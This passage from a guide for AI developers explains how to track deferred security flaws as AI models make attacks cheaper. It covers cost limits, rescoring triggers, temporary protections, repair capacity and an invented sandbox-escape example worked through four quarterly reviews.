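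A developer can use the existing SSVC table to set today's priority and give each deferred flaw a cost limit. When the cost of reproducing the attack falls below that limit, the team has to decide again. This is simpler than adding a question about skill to SSVC, because each new question multiplies the size of the table. A question with three possible answers would expand the patch writers' version from 36 rows to 108.

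### A routine for AI developers

The record of a deferred flaw should start with the skill, cost and access the attack needs. These should be specific enough for a later reviewer to test, such as "A specialist in browser security took 200 hours, using an ordinary account and the strongest public model of December 2026", rather than just "difficult". If the attack has several stages, the record should give the hours for each, because a model may be able to do one stage long before it can do the rest.

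The team then estimates the lead time, including testing, installation and any wait for engineers. If the estimate is six to nine months, it should plan for nine. With the lead time and the expected change in cost, the team can choose between three responses:

- **Repair** if the lead-time rule ranks the flaw above the work it would displace, or if there are signs of hidden use.
- **Temporary protection** if the attack could become cheap before a repair is ready and the team can block it or limit the damage in the meantime.
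- **Deferral** if the team could still finish the repair in time after a warning.

A temporary protection might be a filter, a disabled feature or closer monitoring. *Enumerating Action Priority*, part of the SSVC documentation, allows a lower priority for further work when a protection changes one of the answers, as when a firewall rule makes an exposed system unreachable. The record should name the protection behind the lower priority. Otherwise an engineer may remove an old firewall rule without knowing that a repair was deferred because of it.

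Every deferred flaw also needs an owner who can start the repair, and a date for the next review. CERT/CC wants the managers who own the risk to help set the policy, while security staff check the facts behind each answer. If the owner leaves the company, the flaw needs a new owner the same week.

Some events should force the team to rescore a flaw within days, without waiting for the review:

- A new model reproduces the attack, or a stage that used to need an expert.
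- Somebody publishes exploit code or a detailed description.
- Attackers start using a similar attack, even against another company's product.
- A temporary protection fails, or somebody removes it.
- A product change gives more people the access the attack needs.
- Another researcher reports the same flaw.

A team can notice the first of these only by running a test. The N-day study implies that a strong model's attempts at an exploit cost about $750 per flaw, so testing 20 deferred flaws when a new model comes out would cost around $15,000, plus staff time. Rescoring need not lead to a repair, since a similar attack on another product may turn out to depend on a setting that the developer doesn't use.

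### One deferred flaw through four reviews

In this invented example, a company hosts a coding agent that runs each customer's programs in an isolated environment. A researcher reports in confidence that a customer with an ordinary paid account can break out of that environment and read other customers' files. Developing the attack took 600 hours of specialist work, which the company prices at $200 an hour, or $120,000 in total. Replacing the isolation layer would take nine months.

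The team guesses that attackers would find the attack worthwhile at $10,000, and that its cost halves every six months. The repair has to start well before the cost gets that low, so the team calculates a limit:

- Limit = cost at which attackers would act × 2^((lead time + time between reviews) ÷ halving time)

With nine months of work and three months between reviews, the limit is $10,000 × 2^(12/6) = $40,000.

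The team divides the 600 hours into finding the flaw (200), triggering it reliably (100), building the exploit (250) and adapting it to the live service (50). At each quarterly review, a tester has the strongest available model attempt every stage in an isolated copy of the system. For each stage the model completes, the team replaces the specialist's hours with the cost of using the model.

| Review | What the model can do | Specialist hours left | Model cost | Total cost | Decision |
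|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | nothing useful | 600 | – | $120,000 | defer and monitor |
| 1 | trigger the flaw | 500 | $1,000 | $101,000 | defer |
| 2 | also find the flaw | 300 | $5,000 | $65,000 | defer, prepare a temporary protection |
| 3 | also save 100 hours on the exploit | 200 | $6,000 | $46,000 | defer, reserve engineers |
| 4 | build the exploit alone | 50 | $8,000 | $18,000 | start the repair, switch on the protection |

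Up to the third review, the cost halved about every six and a half months, close to the team's guess. Then, a week before the fourth review, a new model came out that completed the hardest stage on its own, and the cost fell by 61% in one quarter.

The repair now starts too late, because at the rate the team assumed, the cost of the attack would fall to $10,000 in about five months, four months before the repair is finished. The temporary protection has to cover that gap, so the team disables the feature the attack depends on, except for long-standing customers. This is unpopular but harder to get around than a filter.

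The cost of the attack turned out to halve every 4.4 months over the whole year. If the team had assumed that rate, it would have set the limit at about $66,000 and started the repair at the second review. The repair would have been ready three months after the fourth review, while the attack still cost more than $10,000. When a repair is slow, it is worth also calculating the limit with a pessimistic halving time and estimating how much other work an earlier start would displace.

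The table also shows why a model's release has to trigger a test. If the last model had come out the day after the third review, waiting for the fourth would have delayed the test by almost three months.

### How the routine fails

Outdated scores are the easiest failure to overlook because nothing alerts the team when a score goes out of date. ComplianceHub (2026) reports that flaws with identifiers from 2015 and 2019 entered KEV in August 2026, with deadlines of 14 days and 3 days. Attackers may have been using them for years before CISA listed them, but an organisation that had dismissed them because of their age suddenly had urgent work. A team can find outdated scores by counting the deferred flaws it last tested before the current strongest model came out.

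A flaw can also stop being secret without anybody noticing. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI models to find flaws in important software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws in the project's public ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Unrelated changes may have removed some of these flaws, but others were probably discovered independently. A confidential report alone therefore doesn't justify deferring a flaw for long.

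The opposite failure is to rate everything urgent. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers may have been too lenient, and Garrity suspects that better instructions would improve the model's ratings. But if a team can repair only 20 flaws out of 100, a label that applies to 91 of them barely helps it choose. Two warning signs are a growing share of flaws in the top category and a rising number of emergency repairs that engineers later consider unnecessary. One remedy is to limit the number of flaws in the top category, so that anyone who adds one has to say which flaw should move down.

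A repair can make the attack easier by revealing the flaw, as the patches in the N-day study did. In the invented example, a public patch would save an attacker most of the 200 hours spent finding the flaw. If several products share the flawed code, a patch for one also points attackers to the others. CERT/CC treats each affected product as a separate piece of work, so it is easier to see which ones are unfinished. The developer should prepare all the patches before releasing any of them, then track the time between the first release and the last installation.

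Some repairs block only the reported variant. The team can check for this before closing the report by giving a tester a fixed budget to get around the repair. If the old attack cost $18,000 and a new variant costs $20,000, the repair has barely raised the cost of an attack, and the flaw should stay in the queue. A high rate of reopened reports shows that this check is too weak or that staff are skipping it.

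### When there is too little repair capacity

Rescoring a flaw is of little use if nobody is free to fix it. In its first update on Project Glasswing, from May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers. They had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs. Serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

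Anthropic noted that the usual 90-day period before disclosure had only recently begun, and that it was probably undercounting patches. But the backlog has since grown. The Anthropic (2026) disclosure dashboard lists 37,966 candidate findings from the company's models by 2 November. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12%. This share is not directly comparable with the one from May, because it covers all severities and most of the reports went out without independent checks, so some may be false alarms.

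In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected to the lack of detail in the data and thought there was something "fishy" about the figures. Garrity later counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 26,153 findings at that time, so the dispute hardly affects the conclusion that finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them.

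Companies have the same problem with flaws that attackers are already using. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median number they had to patch rose from 11 to 16, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Multiplying these figures gives about four fixed flaws in each year. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall rate, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many flaws as before while the number they had to fix grew. Exploited flaws also became the most common way into an organisation, rising from 20% to 31% of breaches with a known entry point.

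A single new model can push many deferred high-skill flaws past their limits at once. Suppose a team can start four large repairs a quarter and has 20 deferred flaws. The team can keep up if the flaws cross their limits one at a time, but if a new model pushes 12 over in the same week, the last four repairs start six months late. The team should include the likely wait in its lead times. It can also look for one repair that fixes several flaws, and prepare temporary protections to switch on together.

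When the backlog gets too large, an organisation may stop accepting reports. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bug-bounty programmes at curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and at HackerOne to excess reports. Closing a programme stops the queue from growing, but only because researchers have fewer reasons to report what they find.

### Judging the routine afterwards

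Average repair time is a poor measure because it usually covers only finished repairs. In the Qualys data that Abbasi describes, the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, while the number of KEV-listed instances still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million over four years. A survival curve, which plots the share of flaws still open after each week, shows both quick repairs and flaws that are never fixed. For deferred flaws, the clock should start when the attack crosses its cost limit.

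A team can add several measures of its own:

- **Late repairs:** how often an attack became cheap enough to attract attackers before the repair was ready, and by how many months.
- **Forecast error:** how the cost recorded at each review compares with the cost predicted a year earlier. If the predictions are always too high, the limits need to rise.
- **Blind retests:** what happens when a tester who hasn't seen the scores tries to reproduce a random tenth of the deferred flaws.
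- **Regretted decisions:** which deferrals the team would reverse, and which early repairs displaced more important work.

CERT/CC also recommends asking about regretted decisions when reviewing an SSVC table. The team should judge each decision by what it could have known at the time. An early repair isn't a mistake just because the attack never became easy, but if this happens with nearly every early repair, the team is probably too pessimistic.

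The number of successful attacks is the least informative measure over a short period. Suppose a team has 20 deferred flaws and estimates that attackers have a 2% chance of exploiting each one in a year. If the chances are independent, the probability of a year with no successful attacks is 67%. If the team has badly underestimated the danger and the true chance is 6% per flaw, that probability is still 29%.
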